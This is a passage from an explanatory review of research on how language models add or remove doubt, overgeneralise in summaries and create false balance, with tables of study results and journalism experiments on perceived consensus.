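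Telling the model to avoid defensive writing reduced the number of defensive statements to seven, but increased the number of unsupported facts from two to 51. Chang got better results with a more specific instruction, which told the model that it need not consider doubts or claims that weren't in the draft. The model then added one defensive statement and kept 487 of the drafts' 509 claims, compared with 409 without that instruction. The paper's main proposal, a system that uses separate agents to raise objections, select the useful ones and write the report, left two defensive statements and kept about 474 claims. The single-sentence instruction did slightly better on both counts, but it doesn't provide a way to include useful objections.

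These results are preliminary. A single language model assessed the reports and no person checked its judgements. Chang also used a broader definition of defensive writing than Liao and colleagues and tested no other developer's model, so the numbers can't be used to compare how defensive GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6-astra are.

OpenAI has acknowledged a related problem in everyday chat. Its announcement *GPT-5.3 Instant* mentions feedback that the previous Instant model could seem "overly cautious or preachy", and says the new model uses fewer unnecessary caveats. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* says the later GPT-6.2 Astra tends to write more concisely and directly by default. OpenAI gives no count of hedges with either statement, and a concise answer can still contain an unsupported doubt.

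### Ordinary questions

When models answer questions rather than revise someone else's claim, missing doubts seem to be a bigger problem than unsupported ones. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one with a key detail removed. The models often answered even when the question didn't make clear what it referred to. Of all their wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge.

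The hedges that did appear carried some information. The models hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. If a reader starts with even odds that an answer is wrong, a hedge raises those odds to about 2.2 to 1, while the absence of one lowers them only to about 0.85 to 1. The wording separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.56).

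A hedge on a right answer can be justified, since the model may have been guessing. But when the question was complete, only 8.2% of right answers contained hedges. The models were also smaller than the newest commercial ones, and the instructions asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged qualifications.

Models can also go beyond their material by adding claims instead of doubts. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested two small models on questions that the supplied text covered only in part. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about 71% of the missing parts and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Almost none of the errors came from withholding too much. Adding one sentence that told the models to stay within the material cut these rates to zero for Haiku and 6% for Llama, but Llama then withheld information on 7% of the parts the text did cover.

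When GPT-6-astra has the data, it can still be too cautious. *NIBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on brain imaging research, had models decide whether data supported a claim, contradicted it or left it undetermined. GPT-6-astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were equally accurate, at 73.1%, but made opposite kinds of mistake:

| Model | Too cautious | Too certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 22 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 18 |

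This fits the difference between the two models in the writing study. It also suggests that some of GPT-6-astra's caution comes from how it assesses the evidence rather than how it words its answers. But the counts include repeated runs on the same claims, so a few difficult claims could account for much of the difference. Claude's results show that a model with few unsupported doubts can still miss warranted ones.

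### Hedging and the quality of reasons

If models hedged only when their reasons were weak, a reader could use hedges to find the weak arguments. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) provides some evidence on whether they do, although it is about moral reasoning. Nine models gave verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas and then answered critical questions about their arguments. Two language models scored the answers on several criteria, including grounds (whether the claims gave adequate reason for the conclusion) and sufficiency (whether the whole defence dealt adequately with the questions).

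Defences with weak grounds contained more hedges. Words such as "may", "might" and "perhaps" made up 1.34% of their words, compared with 0.88% in the other defences, or roughly ten such words instead of six or seven in a typical defence of about 750 words. Expressions such as "I think" or "unclear" appeared in 27.1% of the defences with weak grounds and 18.7% of the others. The pattern was similar for sufficiency. Hedges such as "often" and "usually" were equally common in defences with weak and stronger grounds, and defences with weak grounds were not noticeably shorter.

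This could mean that models hedge when they have run out of good reasons, or the hedging may itself have lowered the scores. The models usually kept their position under questioning but qualified it, and the scoring treated a narrower claim as a weaker defence whether or not the narrowing was justified. Henselmans and colleagues say their method can't distinguish warranted qualification from evasion. They also searched for explicit concessions such as "you're right", but found none in 96.7% of the defences.

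Differences between models could produce the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two thirds of the defences that failed on at least one criterion. Claude also used more hedging words such as "may" than the other models and was twice as likely to use an expression such as "I think". If one model hedges a lot and scores badly, hedging will be correlated with weak reasons in the pooled data, even if that model hedges no more in its weaker defences than in its stronger ones. Comparing weak and strong defences by the same model would test this. To tell whether each hedge was justified, researchers would also need an independent judgement of how strong the reasons were before the model qualified them.

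## Hedges that models remove from their sources

Models also remove doubts that their sources express. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had language models rewrite sentences from research papers and radiology reports. In one sentence from a study of how doctors decide to prescribe antibiotics, the culture of a doctor's specialty and the influence of peers "appears to be significant factors". In Claude Haiku 4.5's paraphrase, the decision "is heavily influenced by" the specialty's norms and colleagues' opinions.

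The paraphrase drops the hedge "appears to". It also changes "significant", which gives little idea of an influence's size, to "heavily", which implies a large one. A closer paraphrase would be "A specialty's culture and doctors' colleagues seem to be important influences on antibiotic prescribing." Someone who saw only Claude's version couldn't tell that the researchers had been less sure.

### Measuring a change in certainty

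The antibiotics paraphrase is a certainty distortion, because it should have kept the source's meaning but sounds more certain. If c is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1, the change for one rewrite is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

The distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero, however small the change.

Existing classifiers estimate c for one sentence at a time, and Belem and colleagues found that they missed many increases. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence containing "suggested" and 0.999 to a version with "strongly support". The researchers therefore gave an LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini, each source sentence and its new version together, without revealing which was the source. The judge rated which one presented its main finding more confidently, on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". The researchers tested each pair in both orders and counted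 contradictory verdicts as no change.

An early version of the judge detected 99 of 100 deliberate decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases. But it also flagged a change in 13 of 100 pairs that should have sounded equally certain.

The researchers compared the final judge with 129 American adults, who together rated 240 pairs. These people agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the human average, compared with 0.34 between a typical person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. The judge therefore predicts the average reader's rating better than one randomly chosen person would. But because people agreed so little, many readers won't notice a change that the judge detects.

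### Distortion by task

The scientific material was 397 single-sentence findings, which the models either paraphrased or rewrote as a New York Times journalist would. The medical material was 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they expressed doubt. The models paraphrased these or put them into simpler language. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the source's certainty:

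| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | X-ray report, paraphrased | X-ray report, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of these changes were slight. When the researchers counted only the rewrites that the judge called clearly more or clearly less certain, the rates for news fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. The lowest rate in the table, 12.5%, is no higher than the early judge's false-alarm rate, so it may be mostly noise.

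News rewriting had the highest rates for every model. In one source, studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. GPT-5.4 nano kept that phrase, while the Claude and Gemini models wrote that scientists or researchers "have discovered" this. Human journalists also make such changes, but apparently less often. The judge found a change in 23.9% of published news versions of the same findings, although those journalists had more context and did not have the same instructions.

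Shortening a sentence can also remove a hedge, and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than their sources. But several models still increased certainty in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the source's length, so length can't be the only cause.

Most models increased certainty more often than they decreased it. For scientific findings, increases were 1.5 times as common as decreases for Claude Haiku, 1.7 times as common for Gemini and twice as common for Qwen. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama made both changes about equally often. For X-ray reports, the ratio of increases to decreases was between 1.5 and 3 for every model except Llama, which had a ratio of 0.6.

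Belem and colleagues tested whether the models were correcting their sources, making a claim firmer when other information supported it. They asked the models how far they supported or opposed each scientific claim, and found no meaningful correlation between a model's answer and how it changed the claim's certainty.

### Repeated paraphrasing

Text often goes through a model more than once, for example when one person summarises a summary that somebody else generated. To imitate this, the researchers had each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions, and compared every version with the original.

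For scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came with the first paraphrase. For X-ray reports, the share of sentences made more certain kept growing. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share made less certain hardly grew for any model. One report said "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (small amounts of fluid around the lungs). A later version said that they "may be present", and a still later one that they "are present". Each paraphrase after the first starts from the previous version, without access to the radiologist's wording, so small changes such as "could" to "may" can add up.

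The X-ray reports contained 4.84 uncertainty words per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings, so models had more hedges to remove. That could explain the difference, but the study doesn't establish that it does.

### Larger models

The models in the first comparison were mostly small or inexpensive. Belem and colleagues also tested larger ones on two of the tasks. They report the total rate and the rate of increases, and subtracting one from the other gives the decreases. All figures are percentages of rewrites:

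| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | X-ray paraphrase: more certain | X-ray paraphrase: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
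| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Larger Claude models distorted certainty less often when rewriting news, but the full GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version. The full GPT-5.4 also made news sentences less certain twice as often as more certain. With X-ray reports, almost all of its errors increased certainty. The general finding that models inflate certainty therefore depends on the model and the task.

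GPT-5.4 mini was judging output from its own model family, which could have biased the results. But an older classifier that isn't a chatbot also rated GPT-5.4 mini's news rewrites as lowering certainty more often than raising it (16.4% against 10.8%), so the judge's bias probably doesn't fully explain the pattern.

The evidence for whole documents is more tentative, because the researchers haven't validated that version of the judge with human readers. When models paraphrased or summarised academic abstracts, the judge found changes in 15% to 25% of the claims it could match, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In full X-ray findings, the rate was 2% to 5%.

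### Asking a model to preserve certainty

One remedy is to tell the model not to change how certain the text sounds. Belem and colleagues added three instructions one after another: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

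Only the instruction about certainty removed most of the tilt towards confidence. In paraphrases, the share of rewrites that sounded more certain than their sources fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, and the share that sounded less certain fell only from 23.9% to 20.7%, so the two ended up almost equal. About 40% of the rewrites still differed in certainty from their sources. A developer who looked only at the average change would miss this, and a reader who saw only the rewrite couldn't tell whether its certainty had changed.

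Reducing the randomness of the output, by having the models always choose the most probable next word, increased distortion by 9% to 20%. Most of the additional changes were towards more certainty.

### Summaries that widen a claim

A summary can also overstate a finding by leaving out whom or what it applies to. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they came from. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of the following:

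- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- reported a result in the present tense instead of the past
- recommended an action

A summary overgeneralised if it contained such a conclusion and its source did not. In an example from Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a treatment that "was effective in this study" becomes one that "is effective".

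Of 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The models' summaries of those abstracts usually contained more:

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

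Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more common for every model in the table except Claude. Overall, it multiplied the odds of one by 1.9. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies" might work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. The scoring could also contribute, because a summary counts if it contains even one generalised conclusion. If the instruction led to longer summaries, they would have had more chances to include one.

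The researchers also compared summaries of 100 medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. Odds are different from probabilities, so the paper is wrong to describe this as nearly five times as likely. If 25% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, the models' figure would be about 62%.

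Counting hedges would miss many of these changes, because a summary can keep a hedge but drop the caveat about who took part in the study. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broader claims often contained words such as "suggests" or "may".

They also found that summaries were less likely to generalise at temperature 0, the least random setting, which seems to conflict with the result for certainty. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so neither supports a general rule about randomness.

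### Whether going beyond the source is a mistake

Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that a summary can go beyond an abstract's wording without misrepresenting the research. Abstracts are short and cautious by design, and people read summaries partly to learn what a result means. Researchers routinely generalise in their own discussion sections. In Grawitch's view, the study measures how closely summaries follow a text and can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

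This is a good objection, and Peters and Chin-Yee say they did not assess whether the generalisations were warranted. Utrecht University nevertheless called the models' conclusions "inaccurate" in its announcement. "Exercise reduces falls in older people" is a generalised conclusion by the study's definition, but Cochrane's reviewers describe evidence from 59 trials that way. A ban on the present tense would make the best-supported findings in medicine sound like isolated results.

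The objection is weaker when a summary relies on a single study. One abstract concluded that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". The conclusion covered only those 26 weeks and did not mention safety. A doctor might reach the same view after reading other trials, but the summary presents it as this trial's result.

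A summary can therefore be faithful to its source without reflecting the overall evidence. Such a summary is enough for someone who asks what a paper says, but a faithful summary of one abstract may not be enough for someone who asks whether a drug works.

### Abstracts that sound surer than their papers

An abstract may itself overstate the paper's case. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, gave about 14,000 full articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model. The model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the humanities and social sciences journals, the claims were similarly strong in all three sections.

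Paywalls and copyright often limit models to a paper's abstract. A model could match the abstract's certainty exactly and still sound more certain than the authors do when they discuss the result at length. This needn't contradict Grawitch's point about discussion sections, since authors can speculate more widely there and still be more cautious about the main finding than they were in the abstract.

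The study used one model's ratings and one publisher's journals. Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human judgements, arguing that the model's reading of the text is what matters here. He also did not test whether models that see only abstracts give overconfident answers.

### From a set of studies to a conclusion

In the rewriting experiments, an author had already weighed the evidence and chosen a hedge. A model that answers a medical question from several studies has to weigh the evidence itself, and doubt can disappear at that stage too. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called MedEvidence, with 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews. For each question, the models received the studies behind the reviewers' conclusion, sometimes only as abstracts. They had to decide whether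 an outcome was higher, lower or no different with one treatment than with another, whether the effect was uncertain, or whether there was not enough data.

The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions. Three clinicians who each answered 20 questions from the same kind of material averaged about 72%, so the task is difficult for people too.

The models did worst when the reviewers had called the effect uncertain, often choosing a more definite answer. One question was whether daily testing led to more coronavirus infections in schools than sending contacts home for ten days. The reviewers considered the only trial inconclusive, because many test results were missing and the estimate was imprecise. DeepSeek V3 answered that there was no difference, and none of the other models got it right either. The trial was too weak to support a claim of no difference,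 even though that answer may sound cautious.

The models were more accurate when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain. Part of that difference reflects the same weakness, since conclusions of "uncertain effect" usually rest on poorly rated evidence. Prompting the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did not remove the pattern.

MedEvidence can't show whether a model would use the right hedge. It counts "reduces" and "may reduce" as the same answer, "lower", so a model could match every conclusion and still write "reduces" where Cochrane would write "may reduce". The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

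### How one model can make both errors

In the study of defensive writing by Liao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 softened a fifth of the authors' claims when asked to make paragraphs hold up under peer review. In the rewriting study, it made 31% of news sentences less certain and 16% of X-ray sentences more certain. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Liao and colleagues tracked claims in whole paragraphs, while Belem's judge also counted slight changes in single sentences. But they show that the same model can err in either direction, depending on the task.

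The most plausible explanation is that models adopt the habits of the genre a request calls for. A model asked for a newspaper sentence tends to write like a journalist announcing a discovery, and a model asked to prepare a paper for review tends to write like an author expecting criticism. Neither request provides new evidence about the claim. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, which requires no change of genre, the models added almost no unsupported doubts. Genre can't fully explain the changes, since plain paraphrasing and a request for scientific accuracy also changed certainty. Belem and colleagues mention preference training as another possible cause, but their experiments don't test either explanation.

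The two errors also happen in different places. A model usually removes a hedge from inside a claim, by turning "appears to be" into "is", and the sentence still reads smoothly. An unsupported doubt often arrives as a separate sentence about the claim. One answer can therefore contain both:

> Colleagues heavily influence doctors' decisions to prescribe antibiotics. These findings do not establish that the same is true in every setting.

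The first sentence omits the researchers' doubt about whether the influence is real, and the second adds a doubt that would apply to almost any study. A program that counted qualifications would find one in the source and one in the answer, so it might report no change.

General instructions about tone don't suit this problem well, because they push every claim the same way. The instruction to preserve certainty led to fewer increases in certainty, but almost as many decreases as before. When Chang told a model to avoid defensive writing, the model produced less of it but did not stop. Belem and colleagues propose checking each rewrite against its source and rejecting any that change the certainty, though they haven't tested the idea. Such a check could detect a lost "appears to" or an added doubt, but not overconfidence that was already in the abstract.

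## Balancing clauses and the impression of disagreement

A balancing clause can mislead even when both halves of the sentence are true. Suppose an answer says, "Many economists think a carbon tax is the cheaper way to cut emissions, although others disagree." In a University of Chicago poll of leading economists, 93% agreed that a tax on the carbon in fuels would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel economy standards for cars. Another 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. The answer gives each side one clause, so a reader who knows nothing else could easily think that economists are evenly split.

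A balancing clause that suggests more disagreement than the evidence supports creates false balance. Journalists have argued about false balance for decades because hearing both sides is a value of their profession. Most of the experiments on it use news reports rather than chatbot answers.

### Exact counts and one comment from each side

An obvious remedy is to say how many experts hold each view. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether that is enough. Everyone in his experiments saw exact figures for expert opinion, and some also read one comment from each side.

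The experts in three of the experiments were film critics. American participants estimated the scores of ten unnamed films on Metacritic, a site that combines critics' ratings into a number from 0 to 100. Critics had mostly praised five of the films and were lukewarm or divided about the other five. For every film, participants saw how many reviews were positive, mixed and negative. One group also read an excerpt from the most positive review and another from the most negative, each labeled as such.

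People who read the opposing excerpts separated the good films from the mediocre ones less clearly:

| Experiment | People analysed (all groups) | Average gap between good and mediocre films, counts only | Average gap, counts and opposing excerpts | Size of the effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 184 | 35.4 points | 34.3 points | 0.29 |
| 1b | 275 | 33.2 points | 32.8 points | 0.35 |
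| 1c | 281 | 35.1 points | 30.5 points | 0.59 |

The last column comes from Koehler's main measure, which adjusts for how each person used the scale. Measured in points, the effect was tiny in the first two experiments. It was larger in Experiment 1c, where participants couldn't skip the excerpts because they had to rate each one before estimating the film's score.

The excerpts had a much bigger effect on people's general impression of the critics. At the end of experiment 1c, participants rated how much the reviews agreed. The average was 2.53 for those who read opposing excerpts and 3.63 for those who saw only the counts. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since the first group had just read ten pairs of conflicting reviews.

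The fourth experiment used the Chicago panel's views on four economic claims:

| Claim | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel economy standards | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why median US wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
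| A higher federal minimum wage would noticeably reduce low-skilled workers' chances of finding a job | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Each of the 393 people in the analysis saw one claim with its percentages. About half also read a comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. On the carbon tax, one economist wrote, "This is as clear as economics gets", while the other objected that the claim "compares two ineffective approaches".

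Participants rated how much the panel agreed, estimated the chance that two randomly chosen members would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 more economists would agree with the claim. The percentages are enough to calculate the chance of a shared opinion. For the carbon tax it is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%, and for the minimum wage it is about 35%.

When Koehler combined the three answers, he found that the comments had made it harder for people to tell high consensus from low. The comments reduced perceived agreement on the carbon tax and taxi fares but hardly changed it on automation and the minimum wage, where one comment from each side represents the panel more fairly. The pattern was not statistically significant when he analyzed only the prediction about 20 more economists. People who had read the comments were also less likely to think economists agreed enough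 about the carbon tax or taxi fares to guide government policy.

One of the dissenting comments expressed little disagreement. The economist who disagreed about taxi fares added, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose."

### Why the counts were not enough

Koehler's experiments don't show why the comments had this effect, but he considers four explanations. One is that people may fail to allow for how the comments were chosen. In an earlier study by other researchers, people who saw an interview with a cruel prison guard drew conclusions about guards in general, even though they knew he had been picked for his cruelty.

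Another possibility is that people tend to divide belief evenly between the options in front of them. If two comments lead a reader to think of experts as either for or against, the reader's estimate may drift towards half on each side. A simple way to write this is

perceived share = (1 − w) × actual share + w × 1/2

where w is the strength of the pull towards an even split. Among the Chicago economists who took a side, about 98% agreed about the carbon tax and 51% about the minimum wage. If w is 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, the perceived shares are 88% and 51%. The carbon tax loses ten points and the minimum wage loses none, which is the pattern Koehler found.

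The conflict between the comments might also make people feel less sure in general, perhaps because they can't fit two contradictory opinions into one coherent story. Or the comments might cancel out and weaken the influence of the counts, as in the dilution effect. Koehler considers dilution less likely, because excerpts from two typical reviews did not have the same effect as excerpts from opposing reviews. The evidence for this is weak, since people who read typical reviews scored between the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either.

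The explanations suggest different remedies. If the even split is to blame, showing comments in proportion to the number of experts who hold each view should help. If the conflict itself is to blame, reminding readers that the writer went looking for a dissenter should help. Koehler proposes testing both in future work.

### Experiments with news articles

Medical research has discredited the claim that vaccines cause autism. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Dixon and Clarke gave 327 people one of four articles. One presented claims for and against a link, one only claims against it, one only claims for it, and one unrelated information. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided. A statistical analysis suggested that this belief explained their lower certainty, although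 the researchers had randomised only the articles.

False balance may also affect what people do. *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2012) describes a similar experiment with 320 undergraduates, in which readers of the balanced article said they were less likely to have their future children vaccinated.

Other results are mixed. Corbett and Durfee (2004), in *Testing Public (Un)Certainty of Science*, gave 209 students a news story about a study that had found parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet getting thicker. Some versions added a paragraph in which other scientists disputed the study, a paragraph of context about earlier research that had found thinning ice, or both. The students then rated how certain global warming was according to the story, from 1 to 6:

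| Version | Average certainty |
|---|---|
| Neither paragraph | 2.7 |
| Dispute | 3.1 |
| Dispute and context | 3.7 |
| Context | 4.1 |

Corbett and Durfee write that controversy reduced certainty, but the version with only the dispute scored slightly higher than the version with neither paragraph, though not significantly. This makes sense because thickening ice seems to count against global warming, so the scientists who questioned the study were defending the consensus. Adding "other scientists disagree" after a claim that challenges a well-established finding can support that finding.

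In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) measured the size of this effect by asking 714 Americans to estimate what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The average estimate was 68.9% among people who had read no article and 63.5% among those who had read one that set mainstream scientists beside contrarians. The true figure is about 97%. The article lowered estimates by about five points, but people who hadn't read it were already 28 points too low. It had no significant effect on whether people accepted that humans cause warming. Years of such coverage could do more harm, which an experiment with one article can't measure.

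### Weight-of-evidence reporting

Journalism professor Sharon Dunwoody proposed a remedy for misleading balance in news reports in *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting* (Nieman Reports, 2005). Reporters can rarely judge which expert is right, so they quote people accurately and include more than one view. They mean to convey that the truth is somewhere among these views, but according to Dunwoody, audiences conclude that "no one knows what's true".

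Dunwoody advises keeping both habits but also finding out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies, and telling the audience. Her example is an article about whether warming could shut down the circulation of warm and cold water in the Atlantic. It described the views of scientists who still saw this as a major concern, then made clear that most experts thought the circulation might slow but not collapse.

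*When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments on how contrarian views and statements about the broad consensus affect readers' estimates of expert agreement on climate change. Contrarian views lowered these estimates even when a mainstream view appeared beside them, and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. But the estimates did not drop among people who then read a statement about the consensus, and in some cases their belief in the consensus rose. The researchers suggest in Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) that such statements let journalists include fringe voices without making consensus ideas look controversial.

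The consensus can also be stated before the balancing material. When Cook and colleagues told people about the 97% consensus before the falsely balanced article, their average estimate of the consensus was 86.1%. When people instead read an explanation of how the tobacco industry had used false balance to stage a debate, the average was 70.0%, about the same as for people who had read nothing. Some of the effect of the 97% figure is probably memory, because people had recently read the answer. The figure raised perceived consensus by about one standard deviation, but acceptance of human-caused warming by only about 0.3 standard deviations.

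Koehler's results don't necessarily conflict with these, because the experiments made different comparisons. Koehler compared readers who saw counts and comments with readers who saw only counts, and found that adding the comments did some harm even though readers had exact figures. Imundo and Rapp tested whether a statement helps people who have already read contrarian claims. A statement could undo most of the harm and still leave some. Koehler had no group that read the comments without the counts, so his experiments can't show how much the counts helped.

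On a settled question, the safest answer describes the state of the evidence and leaves out the dissenter. If the reader has asked about the opposing view, or is likely to come across it elsewhere, the answer can mention it and explain why most experts reject it. The explanation matters because a count of experts is only a stand-in for the evidence, and 97 experts could all be relying on the same weak study.

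### Models and sceptical users

A model might give a falsely balanced answer to please a user who doubts the science. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for this in 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution from three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). Each question had versions in which the user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Cheon measured how often the answers used phrases that assert the consensus, hedge, or present two sides.

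None of the models shifted to false balance when the user was strongly sceptical about climate change. Llama's rate of consensus-asserting language almost tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185, while its hedges and two-sided phrases barely changed. Qwen asserted the consensus somewhat more, though in a softer tone, and Mistral's answers hardly changed. When the user sounded concerned but not sceptical, there was almost no difference in any model's answers.

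The results were less reassuring in other settings. When a sceptical user repeated a myth about vaccines, Llama rebutted it less firmly than it did for a neutral user. As a user grew more sceptical about climate change over five turns, Llama corrected myths more firmly but stated established facts less firmly. Cheon tested only a modest number of questions in these longer conversations.

Cheon also trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was sceptical. The classifiers were always right for Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral seemed steady only because it had largely failed to register the user's doubt. That may be too strong, because 72% is well above the 50% expected by chance.

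Llama's stronger assertions are not plainly good either, because an answer that becomes much more emphatic for a sceptic varies with the user, while the evidence on climate change is the same whoever asks. Counting phrases can also miss false balance that comes from structure, such as a paragraph for each side with no hedges in either. Scoring the answers directly with a language model showed little false balance, but the scale was too coarse to detect small changes. Larger commercial models may behave differently.

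### Recovering the IPCC's confidence levels

A model that resists a sceptical user still has to identify which claims are settled. For *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 statements from IPCC reports, each labelled with the IPCC's confidence level. They removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to choose between "low", "medium", "high" and "very high" for each.

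GPT-4 did best, with 47% correct when the prompt included four examples. Its average level was almost right, but when the IPCC's confidence rose by one level, GPT-4's average guess rose by only about a third of a level. It gave weakly supported claims too much confidence and the best-supported ones too little. The fixed ends of the scale explain some of this, as they did for people reading the IPCC's terms, but an answer based on such guesses would still make weakly and strongly supported claims sound more alike than they are.

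A follow-up, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), tested newer models on the same statements:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Three people without climate expertise | 36.2% |
| Keyword program written by OpenAI's o3 | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| Small language model trained on the other statements | 53.7% |
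| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |

o3 wrote a short script that looked for words such as "very likely" and "suggest" instead of labelling the statements itself. The script did almost as well as GPT-4o, so some of the models' success may come from the wording of the statements rather than from knowledge of the evidence.

Models nearly solved the task when they could search, but this may be because the IPCC prints the confidence level straight after each statement, so a search could find the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether the models looked up the answer or found the research and weighed it.

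Longer reasoning did not help much. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 41.7% right without reasoning, 45.0% with a little, 35.7% with somewhat more, and 41.7% at the longest setting. Overconfidence increased at first as the reasoning grew longer.

In all these tests, the model answers with a label. A model that correctly picks "very high" could still write an answer with one paragraph for each side.

### How users respond to a two-sided chatbot

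*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) is the closest test of how two-sided chatbot answers affect readers, and it measured changes of opinion. In the study, 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that presented both sides, opposed their view or reinforced it. With the balanced chatbot, 31% changed their opinion, compared with 59% with the opposing one and 33% with the reinforcing one.

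People may have found support for their existing view in the balanced conversation, or concluded that nobody knows the answer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because a change of opinion doesn't show how strong people thought the evidence was. A direct test would repeat Koehler's experiment with chatbot answers. Some readers would see only the state of the evidence, others would also see an opposing view, and both groups would estimate how much experts agree. The test would need to cover both settled and open questions, since a two-sided answer is a mistake only on settled ones.

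### When an answer should give several views

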